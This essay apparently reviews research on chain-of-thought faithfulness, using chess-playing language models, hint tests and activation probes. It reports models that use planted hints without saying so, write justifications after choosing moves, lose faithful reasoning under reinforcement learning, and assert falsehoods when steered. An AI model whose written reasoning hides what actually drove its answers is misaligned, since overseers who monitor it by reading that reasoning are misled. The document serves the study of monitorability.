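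Even a high success rate would not have shown that the explanations were faithful, because a model that chose a move first and justified it afterwards would also write text from which the move could be guessed. Familiar chess language can also make a move easier to guess. In pawn endings, the guessing model recovered the move from 55% of explanations that mentioned a standard idea for such endings and from 26% of the others. The moves were correct in 14% of the first group and 11% of the second.

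*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports that how well a model's reasoning matched its move depended on how the model had learned chess. The researchers trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model to reason in writing before answering. One version first learned mainly to name the best move immediately, while another learned mainly to write out the best line for both sides and evaluate the result. Reinforcement learning then rewarded both versions for good answers, regardless of the reasoning.

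A second language model rated the reasoning from 1 to 10 for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness. Faithfulness meant how well the reasoning agreed with the answer. The table gives the average of the three ratings. Move quality runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best.

| First training | Move quality, before and after reinforcement learning | Reasoning rating, before and after |
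|---|---|---|
| Mainly best moves | 0.62 → 0.82 | 5.0 → 2.2 |
| Mainly best lines | 0.60 → 0.75 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

In one example from the version trained on best moves, the model wrote about moving its king to f2 and making its rooks more active, then moved a pawn to b3. The judge gave the response 1 out of 10 for faithfulness. The text left out whatever led to the pawn move. A judge can spot this kind of mismatch by reading, but when the text matches the move, reading cannot show whether the reasoning helped produce the move.

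### A language model connected to Leela

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built QUEEN by connecting a small language model to BT5, another Leela network. The language model can use activations from BT5's layers as it writes. In each round of training, QUEEN analysed the positions after three candidate moves. Another language model combined these analyses into an explanation of the original position, and QUEEN learned to write the combined explanation directly.

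Over seven rounds, the model's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's blitz rating of 2730 on Lichess. Like AlphaZero, the network learned to reproduce the result of a search, but its training target included reasons as well as a preference between moves. QUEEN might still learn moves and reasons separately, using Leela's activations to pick a good move and then writing the sort of text that usually goes with such moves.

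Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN merely copies Leela's preferred move and justifies it afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN disagreed with Leela's policy 53.8% of the time. This is evidence against simple copying, but QUEEN could still choose its own move and justify it afterwards. In the paper's example, the text names the best move before giving the line that supports it. The later sentences cannot have caused the model to write that move, although the information behind them might have.

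QUEEN also shows that stronger play need not come with better explanations. It plays much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which has an estimated rating of 2071, but it scored lower for its use of chess concepts, with 2.76 out of 5 compared with 3.61. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and may have favoured its own style.

*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) describes the explanations given by C1, a chess model, as faithful. C1 learned from written versions of an expert system's reasoning and reached 48.1% accuracy. Such training can make C1's explanations resemble the expert system's reasoning, but this does not show that C1 uses those explanations to choose its moves.

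### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers often test for unstated influences by adding a hint to a question. In the method described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model answers the same multiple-choice question with and without the hint. If the hint makes it switch to the suggested answer, the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this test and found that models trained to reason in writing often used hints without mentioning them.

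*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives different arguments for the same answer to contradictory questions, such as "yes" to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?" Models trained to reason did better than others but were not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites similar results for three reasoning models, along with research that separates faithfulness from monitorability. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits key factors.

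A model's failure to mention a hint does not prove that its stated reasons were false. Suppose a prompt mentions that a grandmaster recommends a rook move, and the model switches to that move, explaining only that it wins a piece. The hint may have led the model to examine the move, and the model may then have chosen it because it wins a piece. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A researcher could test this explanation by giving the same hint in a position where the rook move no longer wins anything. If the model still switches, the hint was probably enough by itself, and if it does not, the stated reason probably mattered.

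### Answers that a probe can read in advance

The written reasoning might also come too late to affect the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this with five language models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained linear probes to predict each model's final answer from its activations just before it began to reason.

The probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, but only 0.69–0.88 on logic questions. Reasoning also helped most on the logic questions, where it raised one model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. This suggests that the models often worked out those answers while writing.

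Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the activations as the models wrote. In every case, this flipped more answers than adding a random direction of the same size. Some models made false claims to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. The researchers added the direction at every step after the prompt, including throughout the reasoning, so the experiment shows that the direction can affect the answer. It does not show that the activations before the reasoning had already determined the answer.

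A probe can predict a model's answer before the model writes its reasoning, even if the reasoning affects the answer. The probe may detect features of the question that make one answer likely, although the model hasn't chosen anything yet. The model may also have an early preference that influences the answer only through the text it then writes. The next table shows three invented models choosing between a knight move and a rook move. Each number is the knight move's final margin over the rook move.

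| Early preference | Reasoning supports | Model 1 ignores the text | Model 2 follows the text | Model 3 weighs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Knight | Rook | 2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Rook | Knight | −2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Rook | Rook | −2 | −2 | −2 |

If the models normally write reasoning that supports their early preference, only the top and bottom rows occur. The early preference then predicts the move perfectly in all three models, although the reasoning affects the move in all but Model 1. To distinguish the models, a researcher has to create the middle rows, either by keeping the early activations and supplying reasoning for the other move, or by keeping the text and swapping the early activations. The swap has to include every part of the prompt where the model stores the preference, because the model can use all of them when it writes each new word.

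To test whether a language model's answer depends on its written reasoning, researchers have mostly changed the reasoning and checked whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, added mistakes to models' reasoning or paraphrased it. The models' answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others, and on most tasks larger models' reasoning was less faithful.

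Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning in two ways on questions that the models had answered correctly. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Misleading reasoning had a much larger effect on the anachronism questions, where it changed more than half of the answers in every model, even though those answers could be read almost perfectly in advance. The models seem not to have needed their own reasoning on these questions, but the reasoning they were given still affected their answers.

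### Testing a stated reason in chess

In chess, replacing a whole explanation is an imprecise way to test whether the stated reasons affect the move, because an explanation that names a move can give it away. Irrelevant text can also interfere. When Parfenova gave a language model explanations from other puzzles, the correct move was 16 to 18 percentage points less likely to rank among its top three in two of three writing styles. A better test would change one stated reason, stop the text before it names a move, and let the model finish. The control would be to change an unimportant sentence of the same length instead.

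For the knight sacrifice, a researcher could replace the statement that the rook can reach h4 with a statement that a black knight guards that square. If the model then stopped playing the sacrifice, the statement would have affected the choice. If it still played the sacrifice, the statement might have had no effect, but the checkmate on h4 could still be the reason, because the model might have seen it on the board.

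To test that possibility, the researcher could leave the text unchanged and put a real black knight on g2, where it guards h4. With a model like QUEEN, they could also leave the board unchanged and alter only Leela's activations on h4 before the language model reads them. If QUEEN then no longer recommended the sacrifice or mentioned the rook, and similar changes on other squares had no such effect, its choice and explanation would probably depend on the same information. If only the explanation changed, the original explanation would have cited a true fact that had not affected QUEEN's choice.
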